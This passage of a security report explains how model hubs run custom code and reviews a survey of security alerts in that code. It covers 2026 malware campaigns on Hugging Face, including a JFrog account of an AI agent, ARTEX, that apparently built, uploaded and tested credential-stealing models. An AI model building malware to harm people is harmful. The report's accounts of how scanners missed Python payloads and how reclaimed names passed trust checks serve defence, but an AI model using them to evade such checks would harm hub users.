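Hugging Face has also moved existing features out of the Transformers library and into custom code, so not all custom code is new code waiting for native support. One example is DoLa, a generation method that tries to make a model's answers more factual by comparing its final layer with earlier ones. According to the release notes for version 4.56.0, DoLa has moved to a repository whose code users have to trust separately.

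Image generators use another Hugging Face library, Diffusers. Making an image usually takes several models working in sequence, coordinated by a program called a pipeline. Diffusers has its own loader for pipelines that users have contributed. In an early copy of its source, Hugging Face's *dynamic modules utils*, the address for these community pipelines points to the main branch of the Diffusers project on GitHub. A user of such a pipeline therefore runs code that comes from neither the installed library nor the model's repository.

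Other software reuses the Transformers code for fetching and running custom classes. vLLM's *dynamic module*, for example, documents a function that calls it. vLLM may therefore still run custom code for other parts of a model, such as the configuration or tokenizer, even when it uses its own implementation of the architecture.

### PyTorch Hub

Every model on PyTorch Hub comes with code. A publisher adds a Python file called `hubconf.py` to an ordinary GitHub repository. Each public function in the file is an entry point, usually one per model. When a user asks for a model by name, PyTorch downloads the repository, imports `hubconf.py` and calls the matching function, which builds the model, loads its weights and returns it. Unlike Transformers, PyTorch Hub has no option for a repository that contains only weights and settings, so the user always has to decide whether to trust the publisher's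 code.

Custom code can run even if the user doesn't load a model. PyTorch has one function that lists the models in a repository and another that displays a model's instructions. Both have to import `hubconf.py`, which runs the code in it, so they take the same trust flag as the loading function.

For years, PyTorch's loading function assumed that users trusted whatever repository they named, as PyTorch's *torch.hub security improvement* acknowledges. That change added the `trust_repo` flag in version 1.12, but by default the flag initially only warned users that they would have to approve repositories in future. PyTorch's older documentation said that a stricter default, `"check"`, would take effect in version 2.0, and the current documentation, PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025), lists it as the default.

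With `"check"`, PyTorch looks for the repository in the user's list of trusted repositories and, if it isn't there, prompts the user to decide whether to trust it. If the user agrees, PyTorch adds the repository to the list and won't prompt again. `True` adds the repository without a prompt. `False` makes PyTorch prompt the user, whereas Transformers with `False` refuses to run the custom code and raises an error.

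PyTorch's source code also contains a short list of trusted owners, including the PyTorch project and Facebook's research group. For other owners, the user's saved list of approved repositories is convenient, but it doesn't record versions, so a user who approved a repository last year has also approved whatever its owner publishes there today. Caching reduces this risk somewhat in PyTorch, which keeps using the copy it first downloaded until the user requests a fresh one. Transformers by default looks for the newest version of the files each time.

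Pickle can add a second risk. The function that PyTorch Hub offers publishers for downloading weights does not restrict pickle files to plain weights by default. The weights can be on a different server from the code, so a user who has read `hubconf.py` and found it harmless may still be relying on whoever controls that server.

According to PyTorch, running other people's code in one process can also cause accidental conflicts. Two repositories may each contain a package with the same name, commonly `models`, and importing the second can then fail because Python has already stored the first under that name. For the same reason, a program cannot load two branches of one repository at once. Running the models in separate processes avoids both problems.

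### How a custom class replaced a built-in one

A similar accident in Transformers had a less obvious symptom. *Avoid overwrite existing local implementation when loading remote custom model* (Isotr0py, 2025) reports that loading one model with custom code could change which code the library later used for a different model, even with the trust flag off.

The demonstration loads three models in a row in one program and prints the class of each. The first is a small Qwen model, which loads with the library's own Qwen2 class. The second, `gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct` from Alibaba-NLP, has a custom version of the Qwen2 architecture, so the program turns the flag on to allow it. The third is the small Qwen model again, with the flag off, but it loads with the custom class from Alibaba-NLP's repository instead of the library's own, as it should.

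The cause was the loader's lookup table, which links each configuration class to a model class. After running custom code, the loader added the author's model class to the table for later use. Alibaba-NLP's model used the library's standard Qwen2 configuration class, so the new entry replaced the built-in one. From then on, every Qwen2 model loaded in that process got the custom class. This included the third load, even though the flag was off, because the loader treated the new entry as the standard class for Qwen2 models and did not check the flag.

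A maintainer at first replied that this was expected behavior, since the flag is meant to favor custom code, and that users should remove the flag when they no longer needed it. Isotr0py answered that the problem had come to light because removing the flag made no difference. The maintainer agreed that the library should protect its own classes, and the fix went in on 5 June 2025, a week after the report. The loader no longer changes the table when a custom model uses one of the library's configuration classes. The custom model still loads because the loader already has its class and doesn't need to look it up in the table.

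The user had allowed Alibaba-NLP's code to run earlier in the same program, and nobody had attacked anything. The practical harm was that a model could give unexpected results for no visible reason. Users can check for this by looking at the printed class names. Built-in class names begin with `transformers.models`, while custom ones begin with `transformers_modules`, followed by the repository and the commit hash.

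The fix prevents this accident, but custom code can still deliberately change the library's table or any other part of the running program. Turning the flag off for one model is therefore reliable only if no untrusted code has already run in the same process. Starting a new Python process restores the library's own classes but does not undo anything the earlier code wrote to disk.

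## How common custom code is and what has been found in it

Siddiq and colleagues surveyed five model hubs and found custom code in almost 37,000 repositories on the Hugging Face Hub, fewer than one in fifty of the total. They also ran security tools on the hubs' Python files, and the tools produced many alerts but no confirmed malware. In the autumn of 2026, however, security companies described more than thirty repositories whose custom code attacked whoever loaded it.

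### How many repositories contain it

Siddiq and colleagues started with a published list of fifteen popular hubs and kept the five that were public, let programs list every repository, worked with the standard loading functions, and allowed custom code to run. Their results therefore describe only hubs that permit custom code.

The researchers then looked for custom code by checking repository tags and file names. A repository counted if it had the tag `custom_code`, a file named `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`, or a Python file whose name began with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`. They counted every repository on OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models with its own loading library.

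| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The 100% figures arise because PyTorch Hub cannot load a repository without a `hubconf.py` file, and because the researchers' counting rule included every OpenMMLab repository.

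Altogether, 46,097 repositories qualified, though Siddiq and colleagues put the number at around 45,000. On Hugging Face, the custom code in these repositories is supposed to run only if the user allows it, and some of the models do not need it. Siddiq and colleagues therefore overstate the case in saying that the code runs when a user loads the model.

A tag or file name can show that a repository contains custom code, but the model may not need that code to load. DeepSeek-R1's repository still contained DeepSeek's Python files in January 2026, so a count based on tags or file names would include it, although Transformers had been able to load the model without those files for months. A file named `__init__.py` is even weaker evidence, because Python programmers put one in almost any folder they want to import code from, including folders of training scripts that the loader never opens.

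The rule can also miss custom code, such as code that an `auto_map` entry fetches from another repository. Code that prepares images or sound often has a file name not on the list. The rule would count repositories like these only if they had the tag.

The total probably also includes many copies of the same code. Of OpenCSG's 6,165 repositories with custom code, 3,863 date from August 2024. Siddiq and colleagues attribute that jump mainly to a new feature for copying repositories in bulk from other sites. If the originals were on Hugging Face or ModelScope, the same models appear in the total twice. Within a hub, people who fine-tune a model often republish its Python files with the new weights. There must therefore be fewer distinct programs than repositories, but the survey doesn't show how many fewer.

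The count also doesn't show how often users encounter custom code, since a repository that nobody downloads counts as much as a popular one. People who use language models are more likely to encounter it than the overall share suggests. On Hugging Face, 64.4% of the custom-code repositories are for generating text, and another 13% are for feature extraction, which turns text or images into lists of numbers that a program can compare. On ModelScope, most are for scientific and other specialized work.

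The Hub has also grown since the survey. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a report on malicious files in GGUF, another model format, gives a total of 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026. If the survey's 1.74% share still held, about 57,000 of them would contain custom code.

### Growth and famous releases

The number of custom-code repositories created on Hugging Face each month rose from fewer than a hundred in late 2022 to 3,405 in January 2025, and peaked at 4,898 that April. Siddiq and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis of two million Hugging Face models, in which Laufer and colleagues found that a growing proportion depended on custom code.

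Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peaks to famous model releases because the dates coincide. They link January's number to DeepSeek-R1, April's to Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and a smaller August peak of 1,258 to gpt-oss, OpenAI's first language models since GPT-2 with publicly downloadable weights.

The explanation is plausible for R1. Transformers did not yet support R1's architecture in January 2025, so anyone who published a modified version had a good reason to include DeepSeek's Python files. The explanation is weaker for April. Qwen3 came out on 29 April, which left two days for it to affect that month's number, and Qwen3 models such as Qwen3-0.6B load with the library's own code. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that people needed thousands of new repositories for compressed versions in formats such as GGUF, but a GGUF file does not normally need Python code from its author.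 Checking which architectures the new repositories contain could test the explanation. The peaks might have other causes, such as one organization uploading a large batch.

### Which files loading can reach

Model repositories often contain Python files that aren't used to load the model, such as old versions, training scripts and charting tools. A flaw in one of these files can't affect someone who only loads the model, so Siddiq and colleagues tried to exclude them before looking for security problems.

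They collected 128,487 Python files and started from the ones that mark a repository as having custom code. They then used a program called JARVIS to trace which functions those files call, which functions those call in turn, and so on until it found nothing new. In Hugging Face's ResNet example, `modeling_resnet.py` imports `configuration_resnet.py`, so both files would stay in the sample, but a plotting script that neither imports would be dropped. This step left 67,009 files, or 52% of the total.

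JARVIS analyzes code without running it, so it can miss files when a Python program's imports or calls are determined at run time. Siddiq and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound. But JARVIS can also include too many files, because it treats a file such as `__init__.py` as a starting point whether or not the loader would open it. The results are therefore better read as estimates. It is also somewhat unclear which files were analyzed, because Siddiq and colleagues write that they limited the security analysis to the 67,009 files, yet they also describe running one of their tools, Bandit, on every Python file in each repository.

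### What the code checkers flagged

A security alert can point to careless code, exploitable code or malware. Careless code departs from good practice but can't be exploited. Exploitable code contains an honest mistake that an outsider could use, for example by sending the model a specially prepared file. Malware is written to do harm. Someone deciding whether to load a stranger's model should worry most about malware, and the number of coding mistakes is a poor measure of that risk because malicious code can be well written.

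Siddiq and colleagues used three tools that look for mistakes. Bandit checks Python code against a list of risky coding practices, Semgrep matches it against a broader collection of patterns, and CodeQL turns a program into a database to trace how data moves between functions. A fourth tool, YARA, searches for text or byte sequences found in known malware. The table shows the share of each hub's custom-code repositories with at least one alert.

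| Hub | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| OpenMMLab | 75.0% | 12.5% | None | 75.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 46.2% | 38.5% | None | 11.5% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the hubs by safety because the results vary by tool. OpenCSG's percentage is four times Hugging Face's with Bandit, about the same with Semgrep, and one-tenth as high with CodeQL. Some of the counts are also small: the 75% for OpenMMLab represents only twelve repositories.

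Most of the alerts are trivial. The percentages and counts that Siddiq and colleagues give for Hugging Face work out to about 164,000 alerts across the four tools. Four rules, one from each tool, account for 82% of them, and none of the four is a good indicator of danger in model code.

Bandit produced the most alerts, about 95,000 in 2,824 Hugging Face repositories. Of these, 78% were for assert statements, an average of 26 per flagged repository. An assert stops the program if a condition is false. Model code typically uses it to check sizes, for example that a layer's width divides evenly among its attention heads. Bandit flags asserts because Python can skip them when it runs in an optimized mode, which would be dangerous if a programmer had used one to check a password. An assert that checks a tensor's shape doesn't protect against attackers, so skipping it does little harm.

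Another 11% of Bandit's alerts were for passwords written into the code. Many of these are probably false, because Bandit looks for text assigned to a variable with a name like `password`, `secret` or `token`. Tokenizer code is full of variables with "token" in their names, which hold ordinary markers such as the one for the end of a text. The survey doesn't separate these false alerts from real passwords.

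Siddiq and colleagues defend Bandit by citing an earlier measurement that put its precision at 90.79%. Precision is the share of alerts that correctly identify what the rule describes. An alert on a harmless assert counts as correct, so high precision does not show that the flagged repositories are dangerous.

CodeQL's results are even more lopsided, with a single query, for timing attacks, producing 34,132 of its alerts on Hugging Face, or 98%. A timing attack exploits a program that stops at the first difference when comparing a guess with a secret. An attacker who can make many guesses and measure the delays precisely may be able to work out the secret one character at a time. This matters for a website that checks passwords, but code that builds a neural network rarely checks secrets for strangers. Such code does constantly compare tokens, meaning pieces of text, and the query may have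 flagged some of these as secret access tokens. Siddiq and colleagues concede that the flaws may not be exploitable, but still take them as evidence of weak security habits. The alerts would support that conclusion only if the comparisons involved actual secrets.

Semgrep's alerts deserve more attention, though its most frequent rule, which produced 42% of the alerts on Hugging Face, flags the mixing of NumPy, another numerical library, into PyTorch models. The rule is mainly meant to catch problems with speed and model export. Siddiq and colleagues also report that injection, in which an attacker gets a program to treat data as commands, made up half of the Hugging Face findings that Semgrep assigned to a category in one standard list of security risks. Injection made up about 14% of all Semgrep alerts there.

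Some of the remaining alerts could mark exploitable code. On Hugging Face, Semgrep found 1,557 uses of pickle in PyTorch code and 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Whether these are dangerous depends on where the data comes from. A pickle file from the model's author adds little risk, because the author can already run anything through the model's Python code. But if the file comes from someone else, or if `eval` processes text that a customer typed, an outsider could take over the machine even if the model's author is honest.

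Bandit also flagged 3,803 places where custom code downloads something from the Hugging Face Hub without pinning it to a specific revision. Even if a user reads a model's code, finds it harmless and loads exactly that revision, the code may still fetch the newest version of a file from another repository, and whoever controls that repository can change the file later.

PyTorch Hub had a different pattern. Its most frequent Bandit category, with 42 alerts, covers code that could let an attacker run operating system commands, and Semgrep found 16 uses of `eval` there. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the hub is particularly exposed. They may be right, but the sample is only 26 repositories, and a PyTorch Hub repository is usually a complete software project that contains not just the model but also installation and training scripts, which often run system commands for ordinary reasons.

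The survey does not report that anyone confirmed any of the alerts by attacking the code. Its results are good evidence that people who write custom code don't write it to the standards of security software, and that some of it handles files and downloads unsafely. The results cannot show how many repositories an attacker could exploit.

### Searching for malware

YARA, the tool most directly aimed at malware, flagged 2,562 custom-code repositories on Hugging Face. But 83% of its matches were for a signature that identifies a file format for 3D engineering models, which does not indicate malicious code. The signatures for VirtualBox and QEMU, two programs that run virtual machines, had 1,260 matches each.

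The virtual-machine matches are more interesting, because malware often checks whether it is in a virtual machine, where a security researcher may be studying it, and behaves innocently if so. Siddiq and colleagues write in their results that the matches indicate particular files or checks and do not confirm harmful behavior. Those results don't support the word "malicious" in their conclusion, which says that most of the malicious code they found belongs to the virtual-machine category. A few characters that happen to match can trigger such a signature. The two signatures also have identical counts on Hugging Face, on ModelScope and on PyTorch Hub, which suggests that the same text matched both.

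YARA's usefulness also depends on the quality of its rules. Siddiq and colleagues found 70 public rule collections but could use only 25, with 7,657 rules in total, because the rest were too outdated to work with the current version of YARA.

They also tried four scanners that look for malware or unsafe model files: ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit. None found anything in code that loading can reach. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, mainly because the scanners chiefly examine saved model files, such as pickles, and a malicious instruction in an ordinary Python file doesn't have to resemble anything they look for. The researchers also counted only findings in reachable Python code, so a malicious pickle elsewhere in the repository would not have changed the result.

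The sample was skewed toward safe repositories because Hugging Face already scans uploads with ClamAV and PickleScan and removes repositories that people report. A survey of what remains will find little that the same scanners can detect.

Malicious repositories existed before 2026. Siddiq and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues, who used a detection system called MalHug to find 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset-loading scripts. These are few compared with the millions of repositories on the hubs, but they include only what MalHug could detect. The 2026 campaigns show more clearly what such a system has to detect.

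### Attacks that used the trust flag

The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that began on Hugging Face in September 2026, in which someone uploaded what looked like small test versions of Qwen2, an older family of language models from Alibaba. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The campaign targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, using the programs Xinference and GPUStack.

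If the user had set the trust flag to allow custom code, Transformers ran the attacker's program before loading the model, as it normally does. The attacker didn't need a bypass or any other software flaw. The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its code installed a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the victim's hardware to earn money for the attacker. The miner was disguised as a Linux system process, restarted if stopped, and removed rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine. A later one could break out of a container, an isolated environment in which many servers run programs, and take over the server itself.

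ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes a report by the software-security company JFrog on another campaign, from 24 November 2026. A new Hugging Face account offered a supposedly fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. Its configuration pointed the loader to Python files that collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to one of the attacker's Hugging Face repositories. If the trust flag was on, the code ran before the loader read any weights, as in the Qwen2 campaign.

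The attacker also put the same program in two of this repository's pickle files and tried to run code through its chat template, which sets how a conversation is formatted for the model. In normal use, current versions of PyTorch block the pickle files through restricted loading, and current versions of Transformers block the template attack by processing templates in a restricted environment. Some other programs for running models do not apply such restrictions, so refusing custom code would not have protected every user of the repository.

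JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out cyberattacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test, and published the agent's access key and database password. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

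About five hours later, the same account, under a new name, posted a supposed version of Mistral 7B, a language model from the French company Mistral. The repository contained only the custom code and supporting files, with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The code looked for settings and stored models typical of a particular kind of model server, so the attacker may have been targeting one service.

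Hugging Face's scanners also missed the popular imitation of Qwen2. According to Antipov, the scanners that Protect AI and JFrog supply to the hub checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not detect what the Python code would do. The clean result Siddiq and colleagues got from their four scanners has the same limitation. These attacks were simple by malware standards, and custom code alone was enough to get them past automatic checks.

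Transformers natively supports Qwen2, Llama and Mistral, so a genuine model with one of these architectures normally does not need custom code. A user could therefore have noticed a warning sign that the scanners missed when a repository claimed to hold a small Qwen2 model but its instructions called for the trust flag. Leaving the flag unset in Transformers would normally have protected the user, because the loader would have used the library's own code, and a repository without weights would have failed to load. A script that sets the flag for every model removes this protection.

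This test is harder to apply to a new architecture, for which a request to run custom code is normal. An attacker who imitated such a model would look less suspicious, so the user would have to judge the account and the code instead.

### A fake OpenAI model that users started by hand

The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 is often mentioned alongside these attacks, but it did not use the trust flag. In April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text so that people can remove it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` then appeared with a description copied almost word for word from OpenAI's.

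HiddenLayer, the security company that found the malware, published its analysis, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), on 7 May. The repository's copied description linked to OpenAI's real documentation, but it had one important difference from the original: it told users to download the repository and run a script themselves. The script appeared to train a model while it fetched a command from a public website and ran it. On Windows, this led to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without a message.

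The Transformers loader was not involved, so running the script would have exposed a user just as much if they had turned the trust flag off or had never used Transformers.

The program that stole data wasn't in the repository either. The script looked up its next command on another website each time it ran, so the attacker could change the attack without touching the files on Hugging Face. The program checked for virtual machines, including VirtualBox and QEMU, as malware often does. A YARA scan of the repository's Python files would have missed those checks, because they were in a file downloaded from elsewhere in the last step. The repository might not have been in Siddiq and colleagues' sample, since the name of its main script does not match any on their list.

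### How far these attacks reached

HiddenLayer reports that the fake OpenAI model had about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours and was the top trending repository on Hugging Face. The company considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. The attacker probably used automated accounts to make the repository look popular, and some real users may have trusted it as a result. The download count is therefore a poor measure of the number of victims.

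The most popular Qwen2 imitation had 28,412 downloads as of 28 October, but this count is harder to interpret. The whole campaign had more than 32,000 downloads, so this repository accounted for almost 90% of them, and the other 30 averaged little more than a hundred each. Antipov does not report evidence of inflation, but a few servers downloading the model automatically and repeatedly could produce the same pattern. Pluto Security warns that downloads are not the same as infected servers. A download does no harm if the user never loads the model or loads it with the flag off, and security scanners also download files. But a company may download a model once and copy it to many machines.

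Other evidence shows that the Qwen2 attack reached real machines. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. Neither observation measures the total harm, but both are stronger evidence of harm than the download count.

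JFrog knows of no victims of the credential-stealing models. The malicious code uploaded whatever it stole to repositories that JFrog could inspect, and JFrog found no stolen data there apart from the agent's own test. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories on the day they appeared, so few people had a chance to load them. Only two of the 13 were lures. Nine were experiments with a tokenizer loader, and the other two were for storing stolen data.

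The Qwen2 campaign took longer to remove. Researchers found its first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after the researchers complained, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By the time Antipov's report came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular imitation, but a copy under another account was still available.

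Hugging Face also removed the fake OpenAI repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer then found six more repositories with nearly the same script under another account. These repositories had been there since 24 April, almost two weeks before the discovery, and used the names of other popular models, including Qwen and DeepSeek models.

In all three campaigns, the attackers relied on familiar model names and used accounts unconnected to the real developers, so they did not have to break into a trusted publisher's account. Removing a repository prevents new downloads but does not repair a machine that has already run its code. Antipov's report advises owners of affected servers to check the whole system and replace any passwords or keys the code could have read, since deleting the miner may leave the attacker's remote access in place.

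## Whom the user has to trust

Avoiding unfamiliar accounts would have protected users from these attacks, but choosing the right account isn't enough. Anyone who turns on the trust flag also depends on how well the owner secures the account, what the hub checks, and everyone who handles the files along the way.

### Who relies on whom

Siddiq and colleagues divide the parties involved into authors, hubs and users. Users first have to trust the author's intentions, because custom code can do anything on their machine that they can. But an honest author may write code that an outsider can exploit, and someone may take over even a skilled author's account and replace the files. A well-known laboratory's reputation is good evidence of its intentions, but weaker evidence that its researchers write secure code and hardly any evidence that they store their passwords safely.

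The user may have to trust more than one person. Someone who uses a fine-tuned model with republished code has to trust both the original programmer and the republisher, who could have changed the code. If the code is in a separate repository or needs extra packages, the user also has to trust the owners of that repository or those packages.

Users rely on the hub to deliver the files the author uploaded. Siddiq and colleagues argue that a hub's good reputation can lead users to overlook warnings or turn off protections. Hubs rely on authors to publish safely, and authors rely on hubs to check uploads and isolate them when they run.

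Authors and users may rely on checks that nobody is responsible for. Hugging Face's scanners look mainly for malware, unsafe model files and leaked passwords, so they may miss coding mistakes that an author expects the hub to catch. Nobody has to review the Python files in a model's repository, so thousands of people could be running code that only its author has read, even if the model's popularity leads them to assume that someone else has checked it.

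The expectation that the hub will isolate the code is the least justified, because custom code runs on the user's machine, which the hub doesn't control. The loading library could isolate it there, but neither Transformers nor PyTorch Hub does, so users have to isolate it themselves.

Siddiq and colleagues also write that users trust defaults such as `trust_remote_code=True`. In Transformers the flag is off by default, so someone has to turn it on, but that may be a colleague or the programmer of another tool rather than the user.

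### An altered copy of a good model

Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways for an attacker to exploit this trust. In the simplest, the attacker downloads a harmless model, adds malicious code and publishes the result from another account as an improved or compatible version. Such a copy doesn't stand out, because honest people publish fine-tuned and compressed versions of popular models all the time.

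A model's name can mislead the user about who published it. A repository's full name consists of an account name and a model name, and anyone can reuse the model name. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* points out that the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 was `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, while the real one was `openai/privacy-filter`. Only the account name differed, and the fake one looked plausible. Registering a name that people will mistake for another is called typosquatting.

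The repository's download count and trending rank, which HiddenLayer considers inflated, then seemed to confirm that it was genuine. A high rank can also attract real visitors, who raise the numbers further. Even an accurate count shows only how often the files were downloaded, not whether anyone read them.

Since 28 May 2026, users have been able to filter fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions out of the Hub's list of models, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). This makes an original model easier to find, but a copy that conceals its origin might still appear.

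### A hijacked account

Checking the name doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the real account. An attacker who steals the account's password or an access token (a string that lets a program log in) can put malicious code in the genuine repository. The name, badge and download count are still real, but they reflect what the account's owner did in the past. Siddiq and colleagues expect users to turn on the trust flag more readily for a source like this. A list of approved publishers would also let the code through.

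The most misleading signal in this case is probably the "verified" badge next to some organizations' names on Hugging Face. The badge establishes an organization's identity. According to a reply to KhalidF's Hugging Face forum thread, *Organization email domain pending verification*, the company reviews the organization's email domain and grants the badge if everything looks good. This makes it harder to pose as a company, because an impostor can't normally receive email at the company's address. But the review doesn't cover the organization's Python files, and a badge that the real owner earned is no evidence of who is using the account today.

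An organization's name without a badge is even weaker evidence. In May 2025, developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, were asking one another who had claimed their project's name on the Hub. In a message to the project's mailing list, Kastner (2025) described trying to claim it. After contacting Hugging Face, Kastner set up a temporary organization, `DebianOrg`, which needed at least five members before the claim could continue. Another developer had added an official Debian email address to a Hugging Face profile, hoping to connect the two, but it didn't work. Nothing in the exchange suggests that whoever held the name meant harm, but if Debian's own developers didn't know who held it, an ordinary user could hardly have known either.

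Authors can make their accounts harder to hijack. Two-factor login, which Hugging Face offers, makes a stolen password less useful. Access tokens are a separate weakness. Authors who publish automatically have often had to store one in the system that builds and uploads their models, where an intruder could find it. Since 8 June 2026, Hugging Face has let such systems prove their identity without a stored token. Four days later, it introduced service accounts for enterprise customers. These belong to an organization instead of one employee, and their tokens can be limited to what a task requires.

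Both changes should make stolen tokens less common, but only among authors who adopt them. Someone who breaks into the build system could still publish through it.

### An abandoned account name

An attacker may not need to steal an account. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a weakness in how the Hub handles the names of deleted accounts. After an owner deletes an account, someone else can register its name and publish a different model under the old model's full name. Any program that still loads the model by that name will download the new owner's files.

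How much warning users get depends on what happened to the model. If it was deleted along with the account, programs that use it stop working, and someone will probably investigate. But if the owner first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working. Unit 42 gives the example of a fictional dental company that is bought by a competitor, moves its models to the competitor's account and deletes its own. Its customers have no reason to change their programs. If a stranger later registers the old name and recreates a model under it, the redirection ends and the customers receive the stranger's model, without any interruption to alert them.

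The name is misleading here too, but this time it exactly matches the one in the original documentation, so even a careful user who compared the two would find no difference. Programs that load a model by name don't check badges or download counts, so the name may be their only link to the author. If such a program has the trust flag on because the original model needed custom code, it will also run the new owner's code.

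Unit 42 tested the weakness on two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded their own model, which gave them access to the environment where the service ran it. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the service running the model, which Unit 42 considers a first foothold in a customer's systems. The researchers removed the harmful part of each model after the demonstration.

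Vertex AI also showed a green check mark next to models that Google had verified the service could run. Users could easily mistake it for a security check, and it remained next to models whose author accounts no longer existed.

Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models under names anyone could claim. The references appeared in working code and in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, which people copy. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also offered such models, so users could receive one without visiting Hugging Face.

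These were demonstrations by researchers, and the number of affected projects is not a count of victims. After Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking customers from deploying them. This protects Vertex AI's customers but not people who load models directly from the Hub. When Unit 42 published its findings, it wrote that anyone who identified models by name alone was still at risk.

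### Tampering between the hub and the user

In Siddiq and colleagues' last scenario, the attacker alters the files on their way to the user, for example on a mirror (a server that keeps copies of a hub's files) or in a cache of earlier downloads. The author's account and repository are untouched, so all the usual signals are accurate, but they apply to the original model and not to the files the user received. Even reading the code on the hub's website wouldn't help, because that code is clean.

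An altered file in a user's cache can keep causing harm, since later loads may reuse it without contacting the hub. An attacker who can change files on a personal computer usually has other ways to do damage, so this matters most on machines where several people share a cache. Mirrors are a more general concern. For instance, someone who downloads one of OpenCSG's bulk copies has to trust OpenCSG as well as the original hub and author.

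Siddiq and colleagues describe this scenario as possible but don't document any cases of it. It also requires more access than publishing an altered copy, which takes only a new account.

Users also depend on the hub's own security. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attackers broke into part of the company's production systems in July 2026 through its dataset processing. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models.

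### What the five hubs check

Siddiq and colleagues compared the protections on the five hubs they surveyed. They read each hub's documentation and policies and, where the source code was public, checked whether the code matched them. The table shows the protections as of October 2025.

| Hub | Checks on uploads | Malware scanning | Warnings | Isolation of custom code at loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
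| Hugging Face | Automatic scans | Several scanners | Banners, and badges on scanned files | None |
| ModelScope | No automatic checks documented | None documented | About custom code, but only after download | None |
| OpenCSG | Open uploads, with optional moderation | None documented | None documented | None |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review every contribution | None documented | None documented | None |
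| PyTorch Hub | No automatic checks documented | None documented | A prompt before loading, and written warnings | None |

"None documented" does not necessarily mean "none", because a hub may scan files without announcing it. The comparison is therefore more reliable about what a hub does than about what it doesn't do.

OpenMMLab is the only one of the five hubs that requires someone other than the author to read the code before publication. This review makes warnings less necessary. It is feasible because the hub is so small, and Hugging Face could not review all its new models this way. Human reviewers can miss things, but unlike a scanner for known malware, they can ask why a model needs to open a network connection.

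Hugging Face has the most extensive scanning, and has expanded it since the survey. On 23 October 2025, VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, announced that its results would appear on the Hub's file pages, with a link to the full report (VirusTotal, 2025). The networking company Cisco scans every public file on the Hub, including Python files, with a version of ClamAV.

The Qwen2 imitations showed, however, that scanners can miss malicious code in an ordinary Python file. One likely reason is that Hugging Face added outside scanners mainly to protect users from unsafe formats for saved models, according to its *Third-party scanner*. VirusTotal says it is developing Code Insight, a tool that uses language models to explain what code does. Such a tool is better suited to custom code than a list of known malware, but an attacker could write code to mislead it.

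Each upload triggers a scan that can take a few minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. If a file has no badge, its scan may be pending or may have failed. An "ok" badge means only that the scanner found nothing unsafe in the file, not that the repository is approved. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face advises the owner to remove it and warns visitors on the web page, but the warning doesn't reach programs that download the model automatically.

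Siddiq and colleagues recommend that hubs isolate untrusted custom code by default. Hugging Face and the PyTorch project are in the best position to do this, because each maintains both a hub and a loading library. A hub whose users load models with another project's library would need that project's help. Isolation would inconvenience honest authors, though, since some custom code has legitimate reasons to read files or download further parts of a model.

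### What developers believe about the flag

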